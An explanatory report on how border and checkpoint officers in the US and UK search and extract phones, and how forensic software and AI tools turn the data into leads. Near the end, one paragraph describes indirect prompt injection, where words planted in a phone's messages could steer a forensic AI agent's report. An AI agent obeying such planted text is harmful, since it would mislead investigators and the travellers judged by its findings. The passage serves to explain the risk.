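# AI-assisted forensic analysis of phones seized at borders and checkpoints

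## What happens when an officer takes a traveller's phone?

Border officers have long had the power to search travellers' bags, and in many countries they now use that power, or a newer one modelled on it, to search phones. Customs officers look for signs of smuggling and for illegal images. Immigration officers check whether a visitor's messages fit the stated purpose of the trip, and counter-terrorism police look for ties to violent groups. The officer may just scroll through the phone at a desk, or may connect it to equipment that copies its contents into a file, a step called extraction. Software then sorts the copy, increasingly with AI models that search, translate and summarise it. The law often allows all this without grounds for suspecting the particular traveller, which is called a suspicionless search.

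US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) searches devices at American ports of entry. Between October 2025 and June 2026, it carried out 47,517 "basic" searches and 4,564 "advanced" searches, which are more intrusive, according to CBC News data in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *U.S. border device searches near record high*. For Britain's main port power, StopWatch, a group that campaigns on police stops, counts 2,714 examinations in the year to March 2026, while Circuit Magazine, a security trade title, counts 2,614. Both figures count people, not phones.

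The British and American governments both publish their procedures, so readers can follow what happens to a phone during a stop. In Britain, Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act 2000 lets police examine travellers at ports, without suspicion, to decide whether they appear to be or to have been involved in terrorism. Officers must follow the Home Office's *Examining Officers and Review Officers under Schedule 7 to the Terrorism Act* (2025), a code of practice that courts take into account. American officers follow CBP's *Border Search of Electronic Devices* (2026), an internal directive that took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers people leaving the country as well as those arriving. By its own terms, the directive gives travellers no enforceable rights.

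### Selection and questioning

Most travellers are never asked for their phone. *Navigating US Border Searches of Electronic Devices*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, reports that CBP processed more than 419 million people in the 2025 fiscal year. About 3% of them, some 12 or 13 million, went on to secondary inspection, where officers ask further questions and may search devices. Reasons for referral include a problem with documents or a visa, a past violation of a law that CBP enforces, a name that matches a person of interest in a government database, and random selection.

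A British officer needs no grounds to suspect the traveller, but under the Home Office code the choice of whom to examine must not be arbitrary. It must reflect what the authorities know about the terrorist threat, such as the routes that suspects use, a person's behaviour, or a referral from another agency. The officer may consider race or religion only alongside such factors. The officer may well start with a casual conversation, during which the traveller has no duty to cooperate and the officer need not make a record. However, the officer can use the answers to decide whether to begin an examination.

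The examination begins once the officer requires an answer. The traveller must then answer questions and hand over information on request, and wilful refusal is a crime. The officer must explain that an examination does not mean the traveller is a suspect. After an hour, the officer must stop the questioning or formally detain the traveller. A detained traveller has the right to see a solicitor in private at public expense. The examination must end within six hours in total. Prosecutors generally cannot use the traveller's spoken answers in court, but no such rule covers the phone, and police may keep a copy of its contents if they think a prosecution may need it.

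### The passcode and the network

A modern phone encrypts its contents with keys that depend on both the owner's passcode and a secret number built into the phone's hardware. Someone who removes the memory chip and reads it elsewhere therefore gets only unreadable data. Guessing the passcode has to be done on the phone itself, which slows repeated guesses and may block them. An officer who has the passcode can see nearly everything the owner can see, and extraction equipment can copy a good deal that the owner cannot see.

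Without the passcode, whether officers can get into a phone depends on its model, its software version and the tools the agency owns. *How CBP Uses Hacking Technology to Search International Travelers' Phones* (Khabbaz, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, describes products under contract to CBP whose makers advertised that they could access locked and encrypted phones. Advertising from that time is a poor guide to what works on a phone bought this year.

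It is simpler for an officer to ask the traveller to unlock the phone than to get past the lock by technical means. In Britain, the officer's request for information may include passwords, and the traveller must unlock the phone, whether by code, fingerprint or face. In the United States, a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) directive obliges travellers to present devices in a condition that allows inspection. The officer may request the passcode, should record it only temporarily, and must destroy the record once it is no longer needed for the search. If the traveller refuses, CBP may keep the phone and seek technical help to open it. According to *Device Searches at the Border* (2025), a primer from the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, officers must still admit a US citizen who refuses, but a foreign visitor who does so risks being detained and denied entry.

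Next, at least in the United States, the officer asks the traveller to take the phone offline by turning on airplane mode and turning off Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, or does so himself or herself if security or operational reasons require it. Much of what appears on a phone is stored on remote servers, and CBP forbids its officers from deliberately using the phone to reach data stored only there. Disconnecting the phone also keeps incoming messages from changing its contents during the search.

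In Britain, by contrast, a Schedule 7 officer may open the email app on a traveller's phone and read messages that the app fetches from a server, but may not take the username and password and log in to the same account from another computer.

### Basic and advanced searches

The officer normally searches the phone by hand first, opening the photo gallery, message threads and browser history. A federal court noted in *Alasaad v. Nielsen* (2019), which NACDL cites, that an officer can also type a keyword into the phone's own search box. Even without copying any data from the phone, the officer may write down what is on the screen and store the notes in CBP's systems. Under the directive, the traveller should normally be present, but will not necessarily be able to see the screen.

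US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) classes every border search of a device as either advanced or basic. In an advanced search, an officer connects equipment to the device, by wire or wirelessly, "to copy and/or analyze the contents". Every other search is basic. Most summaries define a basic search more narrowly, as a search by hand without external equipment, and the immigration-law blog EB-5 Insights describes it as manual review. But CBP's directive lists uses of equipment that do not make a search advanced if they only make the contents available for inspection, including bypassing a password, overcoming encryption and translating content. On that wording, an officer could connect a machine to get past the lock, have the messages translated and read them, all within a basic search, which requires no suspicion.

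An advanced, or forensic, search requires either reasonable suspicion of a breach of the laws that CBP enforces or a "national security concern", which the directive does not define. Reasonable suspicion means specific grounds that the officer can explain. A supervisor at a senior civil-service grade must approve a search on either ground. A search based on national security alone also needs approval from a regional director or equivalent official, or a delegate of either.

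Schedule 7 does not divide searches in this way. Without suspicion, police may search a phone by hand or with electronic equipment, and a constable may copy its data if the copying is proportionate. The judge in *Alasaad* also treated the two American classes of search alike, because she saw no meaningful difference in the privacy at stake, but she required suspicion for both. An appeal court reversed that ruling.

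### Extraction

To extract data from the phone, the officer or a forensic specialist connects it to a dedicated device or to a computer running forensic software. Practitioners distinguish three kinds of extraction by how much of the phone's data they can reach.

A logical extraction, the shallowest kind, copies the data that the phone's operating system makes available to backup programs. It typically recovers contacts, call records, text messages, calendar entries, some app data, and photographs with the time and often the place each was taken. Messages in secure messaging apps may be missing because app makers can keep their data out of backups. Logical extraction also seldom recovers deleted items.

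A file-system extraction copies the phone's files and folders, including the private databases in which apps keep their records. It can yield whole chat histories with their attachments, browsing records, logs of when the owner opened an app or the phone joined a network, and location records that the owner may never have known about. It also captures some deleted messages, because an app often just marks a deleted message's space in its database as free, and the text remains until new data overwrites it. This kind of extraction needs more access than an ordinary user has, which on a current phone generally means the passcode plus some way around the operating system's restrictions.

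A physical extraction copies the phone's storage bit by bit, including areas that appear empty but can still hold deleted files. On older phones this was the most complete method, and an examiner could sometimes rebuild photographs that the owner had deleted months before. Encryption has made it much less useful, because the raw copy is unreadable without the keys. Many phones also give each file its own key and discard the key along with the file, so a picture the phone has actually erased usually cannot be recovered. On a recent phone, a full file-system extraction is normally the most an examiner can get.

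In practice people use these labels loosely. In *United States v. Kolsuz* (2018), another case in the NACDL primer, agents drove a phone four miles to an office of Homeland Security Investigations, the investigative arm of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where it stayed for a month. An examiner attached it to a forensic product called Cellebrite Physical Analyzer and carried out what the court described as an "advanced logical file system extraction". The product's name and the court's description together use all three labels. Anyone who wants to know what an agency took from a phone therefore has to ask what the copy contains rather than rely on the label.

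An officer who wants a single conversation will often have to copy the whole phone. The text may sit in one database, the participants' names in another and the pictures in a separate folder, and software has to collect all of these to reconstruct the conversation. The phone's own search functions miss deleted records and much of what apps store out of sight. To search everything at once, forensic software needs an index, which it builds from a copy. A working phone also keeps changing its own contents, whereas a fixed copy lets a second examiner check the first one's work. The traveller also wants the phone back long before anyone could read through everything on it.

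The procedures for protecting confidential material also involve copying the phone. If a British officer has reasonable grounds to believe that a phone holds a journalist's confidential material or a client's correspondence with a lawyer, the standard procedure in the Home Office code is to pass it to a police digital forensic unit, which copies it. Somebody independent of the examination then sifts the copy, using search terms that the traveller can help propose, and an independent lawyer reviews what the sift sets aside. The examining officer receives the cleared material only after this review. CBP has a similar arrangement with a "filter team", and copying a phone solely for that purpose does not turn a basic search into an advanced one.

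### Return of the phone and storage of the copy

The traveller may leave with the phone the same day. If the search is unfinished, CBP may detain the phone, on site or elsewhere, and must give the traveller a receipt. Detention should not ordinarily exceed five calendar days, but a port director can extend it. More senior officials can extend it beyond fifteen days, by up to seven days at a time, and the directive sets no final limit. The Independent Institute's *No Warrant, No Explanation* (2026), an opinion article, describes how CBP took four devices from a Virginia family at Washington Dulles airport on 16 October 2026 and then resisted disclosing what it had done with them.

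CBP uses "detention" to mean holding a phone temporarily to finish searching it. To seize the phone, officers need probable cause to believe that it contains digital contraband, such as child sexual abuse images, or evidence of a violation that CBP has authority to pursue.

CBP has a separate time limit for the copy: 21 days from the end of the search to decide whether to keep any of it. With probable cause, it may keep copies of the relevant information. Without probable cause, it may still keep information "relating to immigration, customs, and other enforcement matters", which is a broad exception. If CBP has passed the phone or the copy to Homeland Security Investigations for investigation, that agency's policy applies instead.

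British police may hold a phone for up to seven days to examine it, or longer if they believe it may be needed for a criminal case or a deportation decision. They may keep a copy of its contents for as long as they need it to determine whether the traveller is or has been involved in terrorism. This period has no fixed limit, so they can keep the copy after returning the phone.

### The ladder of legal thresholds

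The powers in a stop like this one differ mainly in how much justification the officer needs. Some require no suspicion at all. Others require reasonable suspicion, or the higher standard of probable cause, which in American law means a fair probability, on the known facts, that a search will turn up contraband or evidence of a crime. The strictest requirement is a warrant, which needs no stronger evidence than probable cause but requires a judge's approval before the search.

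In the United States, the legal standard depends on where officers take the phone and what they do with it. At the border, a Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officer may scroll through a traveller's phone without any suspicion, but needs reasonable suspicion or a national security concern to extract its contents, and probable cause to seize it. Police who arrest the same person away from the border generally need a warrant to look through the phone, as the US Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014).

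Some regimes require suspicion before a phone search, and courts disagree even within one country. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *United States v. Cano* (2019) that a forensic search at the border requires reasonable suspicion that the device itself contains digital contraband. It ruled that the officers' searches of the phone had gone too far, even though they had found cocaine in the traveller's tyre. *Canadians could face more phone searches at U.S. border after court ruling* (Buia, 2026) reported that the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held on 17 September 2026 that border officers may search a phone with neither a warrant nor reasonable suspicion. CBP regards its own suspicion rule for advanced searches as stricter than the constitution demands. Where courts agree, the rule is agency policy, which CBP could withdraw.

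### Borders and inland checkpoints

All these powers depend on the person being a traveller. American courts have long held that a state's interest in controlling what enters is strongest at the border, and that travellers should expect less privacy there than at home. Laperruque (2026), in *Circuit Court Ruling on Border Searches Deals Serious Blow to Privacy Rights*, objects that this reasoning suits a barge or a suitcase much better than a phone, which poses little risk of smuggling but holds a great deal of private information. Even if that objection fails, the courts' reasoning is weaker for searches farther from the border.

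CBP's directive applies at the physical border, its "functional equivalent" and the "extended border". The functional equivalent is usually an international airport, which may be a thousand miles inland but is the first practical place to inspect someone who arrives on a flight from abroad. An extended border search happens later or further inland, when officers have good reason to believe that the person or goods recently crossed the border. Courts have generally required reasonable suspicion for these searches.

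People stopped at an inland checkpoint may not have crossed any border. The US Border Patrol, part of CBP, runs checkpoints on some highways, and the Supreme Court has allowed its agents to stop cars there briefly and ask about immigration status without suspicion. To search the car, they need consent or probable cause. Reason's *Border cops can search your phone whenever they want* (2026) extends the phone-search power, in its headline, to anywhere within 100 miles of the border. The device directive doesn't mention that distance, which comes from a federal regulation on how far from the border agents may board vehicles to look for people who are in the country unlawfully. Agents at a checkpoint can lawfully search a phone with the owner's consent, with a warrant or in an emergency. In other countries, police and soldiers at internal checkpoints may draw on policing, emergency or military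 law, so the legal grounds for obtaining a passcode, looking through the phone by hand and copying its data can be quite different.

To use Schedule 7 at a port, an officer must believe that the person's presence there is connected with a journey, and standing in a departure lounge may not be enough to justify that belief. The power also applies in the border area in Northern Ireland, where a person's reason for being present may be less obvious. There, the officer may first require answers to find out whether the person is crossing the border. The journey can be domestic too, because the power covers flights within Great Britain. A passenger flying from London to Edinburgh can face the same examination, and the same demand for a passcode, as one arriving from abroad.

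## How does software turn a phone's contents into leads?

An extraction gives the examiner a copy of the phone's data, but a person can read very little of it directly. Software first decodes the apps' databases into readable records. It then compares files with lists, labels pictures, turns speech into text, and searches and links the results. Much of this technology is old, and some of it involves no AI. The main commercial products began to include large language models (LLMs), AI models that read and write text, in about 2025. Most public information about these products comes from their makers, and a given border agency may never have bought an advertised function, or may have switched it off.

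### Decoding the apps

Most apps keep their data in SQLite databases, each of which is a single file containing tables. A phone holds many of these databases. The two test phones in *Scalable PII Discovery in Mobile App Databases via Hypothesis-Driven Search* (Khatiwala, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) were a Samsung with 1,531 and an iPhone with 1,504.

Apps often store a message's text separately from its sender's name, so a parser, a small program written for one particular app, has to join the two. The parser also converts the message's time from a count of seconds into a date and time, and produces a readable record that points to the source file. Many systems count seconds from the start of 1970, but Apple's own apps often count from the start of 2001, so a parser that uses the wrong starting point misdates a message by 31 years. An error that large is obvious, but a two-hour time zone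 error is much harder to notice and could make it look as if a traveller was somewhere at a time when they weren't.

A parser works only on the database layout it was written for, and app companies change their layouts without announcing it. *Structural Inference in Undocumented Mobile Databases* (Khatiwala, Patel and Xu, 2026) cites earlier research in which even minor changes broke widely used tools. Vendors therefore keep rewriting their parsers. The Swedish company MSAB, for example, updated its decoding of Signal, Telegram and Google Messages in its Q2 2026 release (Forensic Focus, *MSAB Closes Key Evidence Gaps With Q2 2026 Suite Release*, 2026). When a parser fails, the examiner may get an error or just see fewer messages than the phone contains.

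A parser can also finish its run and still produce faulty output. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, ran a toolkit called ALEAPP over a copy of an Android test phone's data. All 388 parsers completed and produced 51,849 files. When the researchers reviewed the output, they found a duplicate export and error traces in 13 groups, and kept only 26 kinds of record for the rest of their work.

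LLMs can help with apps for which no parser exists. Khatiwala, Patel and Xu had GPT-4.1, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, write database queries. They gave it a list of the tables and columns in a database and a question in plain English. This worked well on Android's tidy text-message database. On Snapchat's, the model frequently linked the wrong tables, which can attribute one person's messages to another. The query still ran without an error and returned a plausible answer.

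### Known files and altered copies

Software can recognize files that somebody has already catalogued without interpreting their contents. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, its fingerprint. The fingerprints that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2016) publishes are 40 letters and digits long. Identical files always have the same fingerprint, but changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different one. Two different files practically never share a fingerprint by accident, so an exact match is about the most dependable result in the analysis.

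Examiners use such lists both to discard files and to find them. NIST's list covers ordinary software, including mobile apps, so an examiner can set aside the thousands of files that come with apps. It includes no fingerprints of illegal images, so police look for those with other collections, such as one that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and the software firm Cyacomb released for scanning suspects' devices. That collection covered 1.7 million child sexual abuse images, according to the foundation's *New tool allows police around the world to scan* (2023).

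The British government's own Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, a scan for this material is in use at the UK border, takes about 15 seconds and "is not a download". Reading all 256 gigabytes of storage on either of the two test phones described above would take more than four minutes, even at a gigabyte a second, so a 15-second scan presumably checks only some of the files, or parts of them. If so, a scan that finds no match doesn't rule out such material being on the phone.

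A match shows that the file is on the phone but not how it got there, and some messaging apps automatically save every picture from a group chat. Exact matching also misses altered copies. This is a serious gap because many apps compress photographs before sending them, and the compressed copy has a new fingerprint.

Perceptual hashing is designed to give similar pictures similar fingerprints. In one simple version, software shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down. For each pair of neighbours in a row, it then records whether the left square is brighter than the right. That makes eight comparisons in each of eight rows, or 64 bits. Compressing or slightly brightening the picture flips only a few bits. The software counts the bits that differ between two fingerprints (the Hamming distance) and flags the picture if the count is no higher than some threshold.

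Choosing the threshold is difficult because a stricter one reduces false matches but misses more altered copies. At a threshold of 10 bits, two random 64-bit strings match about once in 100 million comparisons. The average device in an investigation holds more than 32,000 images, according to Cellebrite's *Pathfinder*, a product page from the Israeli company whose software featured in the *Kolsuz* case. Checking 32,000 images against 1.7 million fingerprints takes about 54 billion comparisons and would produce roughly 540 matches by chance. Real pictures aren't random strings, and plain ones, such as scanned pages, resemble each other more than chance would suggest. Longer fingerprints help a great deal (PDQ, which Facebook published in 2019, uses 256 bits), but somebody still has to look at each match.

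### Pictures, video and faces

Forensic software uses classifiers, which are neural networks trained on labelled examples, to sort pictures that nobody has catalogued. A classifier scores each picture for each category, and the software files the picture under any category whose score is high enough. Cellebrite lists 35 default categories for Pathfinder, its tool for analysing several devices together, and lets customers add their own. MSAB's analysis program sorts images into weapons, drugs, people and other groups, according to MSAB's *XAMN*. For video, the software must choose which frames to show or analyse. MSAB now takes its preview frames at scene changes instead of at fixed intervals, so a reviewer is less likely to miss a short scene.

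These categories describe what a picture looks like, so a toy pistol, a still from a video game and a news photograph can all end up under "weapons", while a real gun at an odd angle may be missed. The score also doesn't show who took the picture or whether the traveller ever opened it. An officer who clicks on the weapons folder sees all the hits together, without the conversations they came from, which can make them look much worse than they did in the chat.

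Face grouping works differently because the software has no fixed categories to sort faces into. A network turns each face into a list of numbers, and it is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person. The software then groups faces with similar lists. An examiner can then see that one person appears in 200 photographs, but not who that person is. If the examiner already has a picture of someone, the software can search for that face. The manual for MOBILedit, another forensic program, describes comparing a reference photo with still images and video frames. An older version of a rival product also offered filters by age, gender and race, according to Oxygen Forensics' *New Facial and Image Categorization Can Now Identify Faces Wearing Masks*.

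Software that groups photos by face can merge two sisters into one person, or split one man into two because he grew a beard. It also creates groups for strangers in the background. An examiner who assumes that each group is someone the owner knows could mistake a waiter in several holiday photos for a contact.

### Turning sound, screenshots and other languages into text

Search tools work best on text, so software converts as much of the phone's contents to text as it can. Text recognition extracts the words from screenshots and photographed documents. It is less reliable on handwriting, stylised lettering and blurred images. It also confuses characters such as 0 and O, and one such error makes a passport number wrong.

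The makers of commercial tools rarely describe how their speech processing works, but a European research project has described its own. *Autocrime* (Madikeri, Motlicek and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform for analysing phone calls that police have lawfully intercepted. The platform first finds the speech in a recording, then separates the speakers and compares their voices with those in other calls. A speech recogniser transcribes the call in any of seven languages, and another program picks out the people, places and organisations in the transcript, but that program handled only English and German. The platform could therefore transcribe an Arabic call but not extract names from it, so anyone the callers mentioned would be missing from the later analysis.

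Vendors claim wider coverage for their commercial products. Cellebrite advertises translation from more than 60 languages in Pathfinder and, according to Cellebrite (2026), about 120 in its newer product, Genesis. MSAB's software identifies the main languages on a phone while decoding the data, so the examiner knows early whether to find a translator, according to MSAB's *Q4 2025 Major Release is now available* (2025). MSAB also promotes language information to border agencies as a clue to identity. Its *Mobile forensics solutions for border control* says a phone's contents can show within minutes where someone has been and "what languages and dialects they speak".

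Machine translation has most trouble with slang, dialect and text that mixes languages. It can also mistake a name for an ordinary word, so the Turkish name Deniz may be translated as "the sea". The English usually reads smoothly even when it is wrong, so an officer who doesn't know the original language gets no warning of a mistake. Translations of voice messages are more prone to error because the speech is transcribed first, and any mistakes in the transcript carry over into the translation.

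### Keywords, watchlists and identifiers

Once the contents are text, the oldest method is keyword search, which returns every record that contains a term from a list. It is predictable, and anyone can check a hit in seconds. But it misses synonyms and misspellings that aren't on the list, and it can't distinguish a threat from a joke that uses the same word. Oxygen Forensics' *Introducing Oxygen Forensic Detective v.18.0* describes a function that translates a term into other languages and searches for all the versions at once.

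Watchlist matching applies the same idea to phone numbers, email addresses and names. It dates back to at least 2017, when Police Magazine reported that MSAB's products could check phone data against lists of criminal or terror suspects. A phone number is fairly strong evidence of a connection, although phone companies reassign old numbers to new customers. A name is much weaker evidence because many people can share it. A single Arabic or Russian name can also have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so software that accepts only exact matches can miss the right person, while accepting variant spellings brings in more strangers.

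Software has to find identifiers before it can compare them. A pattern-matching tool searches for text that looks like an email address or a phone number. On 25 app databases from the two test phones, one well-known tool returned 6,046 supposed email addresses, where human annotators had counted 15. Pattern matching is also little use for finding people's names, which have no fixed format.

Khatiwala, Afolabi and colleagues used an LLM to find the database columns that hold a given type of information, such as phone numbers. For each database, the model used the table and column names to pick a column that might hold phone numbers, then checked up to 15 sample rows and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1. If it classified the column as holding phone numbers with a score of at least 0.6, the software extracted everything in the column. If the result was uncertain, the model could try once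 more. This avoids searching thousands of irrelevant columns, but if the model misses a column that does hold phone numbers, the examiner never sees them. The results also depended heavily on the choice of model.

### Timelines, maps and contact graphs

Once records are linked to people, times and places, software can arrange calls, messages, photographs and web visits in a timeline. MSAB's software also joins a conversation that two people had across several apps into one thread, and marks which app each message came from. This helps the reader, provided the software has correctly matched the accounts to the same two people.

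Forensic software builds maps from photographs, Wi-Fi records, app data and, where investigators have them, phone companies' records of which masts a phone connected to. Computer Weekly's *AI tools offer ‘near-real-time’ analysis of data from seized mobile phones* describes a demonstration in which Cellebrite used Guardian Investigate, its platform for teams working on a case, to track a person's movements from mast records and Google Maps data. A mast connection shows only that the phone was within the mast's range, which can be several kilometres, but the map may show it as a dot. Photographs can be more misleading. If a cousin sends the traveller a picture from Beirut with its coordinates intact, poorly designed software may record that the traveller was there.

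A contact graph shows each person or account as a point, with a line between any two that have communicated. A thicker line usually means more messages. Software can then calculate who has the most connections and which people form clusters. Madikeri and colleagues included both kinds of calculation, one of them to identify the most "influential" people in the network. They also warned that prepaid and shared phones make it uncertain who is using a number. Even if every line is correct, a central position doesn't show what someone does, because a football coach or a landlord can have the most connections.

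A communication graph built from a single phone always puts the owner in the middle and leaves the other people mostly unconnected, because apart from group chats, the phone records only the owner's own communications. Since this pattern results from where the data came from, it can't show whether the owner runs a group.

Guardian Investigate also looks for unusual behaviour. Computer Weekly reported that it can pick out two people in regular contact who suddenly stop communicating, or someone who switches a phone to airplane mode. Either could be a useful lead in a murder inquiry, but at an airport the switch to airplane mode is nearly worthless as a lead, because flight crews tell passengers to do it and CBP officers ask travellers to do it before a search.

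### Links across phones

Combining data from two or more phones fills gaps in the graph. The software converts phone numbers and addresses to a standard form, finds those that appear on more than one device and links the matching entries. GovNet's *Digital Forensics and Fraud Investigation* describes a demonstration of Pathfinder in which the operator started with two devices and the tool immediately showed a previously unidentified third person who was in contact with both.

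To produce good leads, the software has to identify which accounts belong to the same person. Cellebrite calls this "person attribution", and MSAB's XAMN has a similar feature for linking numbers and chat names to a person. If the software wrongly merges two men who used the same phone number in different years, every message, place and contact of one becomes part of the other's history.

Pathfinder can also search across separate cases, so a phone that officers examine today may share a contact with one from last year. The search can find that link only if the agency kept last year's copy, so retention rules matter a great deal. MSAB slides published by the German transparency group FragDenStaat show phone data from Heathrow's terminals going to a central repository. As such a collection grows, it yields more links, and a growing share of them will be harmless, such as two strangers from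 the same town having the same dentist.

### Searching by meaning

All of the search methods so far need the examiner to know what to look for. Embedding search relaxes that. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a model produces from a passage of text. The training makes passages with similar meanings point in similar directions. To compare two embeddings **a** and **b**, software usually calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

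similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The software calculates an embedding for every message in advance, which is a list of numbers that represents the message's meaning. When the examiner types a description, the software calculates an embedding for it too and returns the messages with the highest cosine similarity. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means they have little in common. Some models give an English sentence and its Spanish translation similar embeddings, so the search works across languages. Others handle both pictures and text, so a description can find a photograph.

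The Canadian company Magnet Forensics sells a search tool of this general kind. An investigator can type "pictures of weapons" or "video of a white pickup at night" and get a ranked grid of results, according to the company's *Smarter searches, faster results*. Magnet tells users there that "AI ranks but you validate", and doesn't say whether the tool uses embeddings.

Ranking matters a great deal when officers search people they don't suspect, because it can produce results even from innocent people's phones. A keyword search of such a phone often finds nothing, but an embedding search always has a nearest result. Unless the software applies a cut-off, a query such as "planning an attack" returns the ten closest matches on every phone. On most phones these will be messages about video games, football or surprise parties, but the officer sees them in the same format as results from a terrorist's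 phone.

Retrieval adds an LLM to this kind of search. The examiner asks a question, the software fetches the passages that seem most relevant, and the model writes an answer from them, ideally with a link to each source. This lets the model answer questions about a phone whose contents would be too long or too expensive to process in full. But the model receives only the fetched passages, so if the crucial message ranks fortieth and the software fetches the top twenty, the answer will omit it without indicating that anything is missing.

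### An invented example: the four shirts

Suppose an officer who reads only English is searching a traveller's phone for signs of forged passports. The phone contains a Spanish conversation in which "shirts" is code for forged passports. The sender first writes "Son cuatro camisas, 300 cada una" (it's four shirts, 300 each), later "Mándame las fotos con fondo blanco" (send me the photos with a white background), and finally "Las camisas ya están planchadas, tu primo las recoge el jueves" (the shirts are ironed now, your cousin is picking them up on Thursday). Elsewhere on the phone, the traveller has written a reminder to renew a passport.

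| Method | What the officer enters | What the officer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | "passport", which the software also translates as "pasaporte" | The renewal reminder, and nothing from the conversation about shirts |
| Translation | The last message | "The shirts are already ironed, your cousin is picking them up on Thursday" |
| Embedding search | "handing over forged documents" | Probably the renewal reminder near the top, with the shirts further down among parcel deliveries and other pick-ups |
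| LLM with retrieval | "Is anyone arranging false documents?" | If the search fetches all three messages, perhaps a note that the price and the white background are odd for shirts, and that "shirts" may mean identity documents |

The translation is perfect but doesn't help the officer. Only the LLM might connect the three messages, because the clue is in how they fit together. It may still miss the clue if the search retrieves only one of the messages or the LLM interprets "shirts" literally.

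Suppose instead that the traveller sells clothes online. Sellers iron shirts, photograph them against a white background and have a relative pick them up. A price of 300 euros would be strange, but 300 Mexican pesos would be ordinary, and the messages don't mention a currency. The LLM could write the same note about this innocent conversation, especially since the officer's question suggested the answer. The best check is to open the photographs and see whether they show faces or shirts.

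### Summaries and agents

In February 2025, Cellebrite announced generative AI functions for its Guardian platform that summarise and translate chats and explain browsing histories. A summary condenses thousands of messages into a few paragraphs. It can leave out the message that changes the meaning of the others, miss sarcasm, or attribute a remark to the wrong person. It can also contain statements with no basis in the data, known as hallucinations. When Das and colleagues had three LLMs write reports on two phones, 163 of the 612 claims lacked support.

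An agent is an LLM that can run searches and other tools and use the results to choose its next step. According to Magnet Forensics' *Smarter analysis, faster truth*, the company's agent, Intelligent Insights, runs several searches at once, writes a brief with three to five key findings and links to the evidence, then suggests further searches. One component warns investigators if their question is leading, which might have helped the officer in the example, and another checks the finished brief for hallucinations. The company describes the results as "leads — not conclusions". Magnet was offering the product in early access in 2026.

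Cellebrite sells two such products. One of them, Genesis, is for a single investigator or a small unit. It went on general sale to North American state and local agencies in June 2026, and by August Cellebrite was also selling it in Britain and Australia. Genesis works like a chatbot and accepts more than 35 kinds of evidence, including phone data, call records, images and audio. Cellebrite reports that early customers finished weeks of work in an hour. Investigators can restrict Genesis to what a search warrant allows, but border searches usually have no warrant.

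Guardian Investigate, a tool for whole teams, brings phone extractions, call records, CCTV footage and documents into one workspace, according to Cellebrite's *Guardian Investigate* (2026). In an example from Cellebrite, an investigator asks how two subjects are related and receives a timeline in which every entry links to its source.

It isn't entirely clear where Genesis processes the data. Computer Weekly described it as a tool for organisations that want to keep their data in-house, but Cellebrite describes it as software as a service, which normally runs on servers outside the customer's premises. Cellebrite also says that Genesis retains no customer data. An agency that copies the phones of people it doesn't suspect would do well to find out where the data is processed before buying Genesis.

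Some agents also search for information outside the phone. In the demonstration for Computer Weekly, Cellebrite's Matt Goeckel had Guardian Investigate identify a phone's owner from the email addresses used to log in to its apps. The agent searched public internet sources for those addresses and could return profile pictures, usernames, phone numbers and home addresses. The resulting file on the owner can therefore include information that was never on the phone. If the agent mistakes someone with the same name for the owner, its later searches will collect accurate information about the wrong person.

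Agents also have a weakness that ordinary search tools do not. They read text from the phone that anybody could have written, and the model may treat words in a message as an instruction, a problem known as indirect prompt injection. Khatiwala, Afolabi and colleagues limited the risk by giving their agent tools that could read the databases but not change them. That protects the evidence, but a planted instruction could still distort what the agent reports.

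Vendors try to address most of these problems by linking each finding to its source and relying on a person to check it. The links make checking faster, but they can't reveal what the software missed or prove that the summary of a message is accurate. Peter Sommer, a forensic expert who knows Cellebrite's technology, told Computer Weekly that investigators have to check the original data by hand if the evidence is to stand up in court. The defence can insist on this check in a prosecution, but a visitor turned away at the border because of a summary may never get the chance.

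## Which border agencies are known to use AI on phones?

The clearest official evidence concerns US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which has listed the review of phone data among its uses of AI. That entry covers investigations, not searches of travellers at the border. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has said publicly that it wants to use AI to analyse extracted data. It has since bought more forensic software, but its purchase records don't show that any of it uses AI. There is even less evidence for British agencies.

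An agency's own account of using a tool counts here as documented use. A contract is weaker evidence because it shows only procurement, and a published plan shows only an intention. An inference from a vendor's customer list is the weakest evidence, since most forensic companies sell products both with and without AI functions.

| Agency | Strongest public evidence about AI and phone data | Grade |
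|---|---|---|
| ICE | An entry in the January 2026 AI inventory for reviewing phone data in investigations | Probably documented use, but press accounts don't give the stage of deployment |
| CBP | A June 2025 request for analysis software, including AI | Stated intention, plus procurement of forensic software |
| UK Home Office at Manston | Unnamed technology on site and a stated aim of analysing phone data | Stated intention to analyse, with no mention of AI |
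| UK counter-terrorism police | A power to copy phones with electronic equipment | Nothing established about AI either way |
| Canada Border Services Agency | Licences from Magnet Forensics, which sells AI tools | Procurement of software; AI is only an inference |

### CBP's request of June 2025

On 20 June 2025, CBP issued *Digital Forensics (DF) Analytics* (2025), a request for information, which American agencies use to survey the market before inviting bids. CBP wrote that it already used many extraction tools and now wanted software to analyse the data officers had extracted. The software would need to take in text, audio, pictures and video from different sources and find patterns, connections and leads for border enforcement.

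The volume of data helps explain the request. CBP carried out advanced searches of more than 4,000 devices in the 2024 fiscal year. If each device held 32,000 images, the average Cellebrite gives for investigations, they would have held about 130 million images in total. CBP searched about 47,000 devices in all that year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in US immigration policy. Washington Technology's *CBP seeks analytics tech to aid digital forensics* mistakenly gave 4,000 as the number of all searches.

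CBP gave four examples of what it had in mind, including searching a list of text messages for patterns or "hidden language" that an officer might not notice at first. The invented example of the four shirts involves the same problem.

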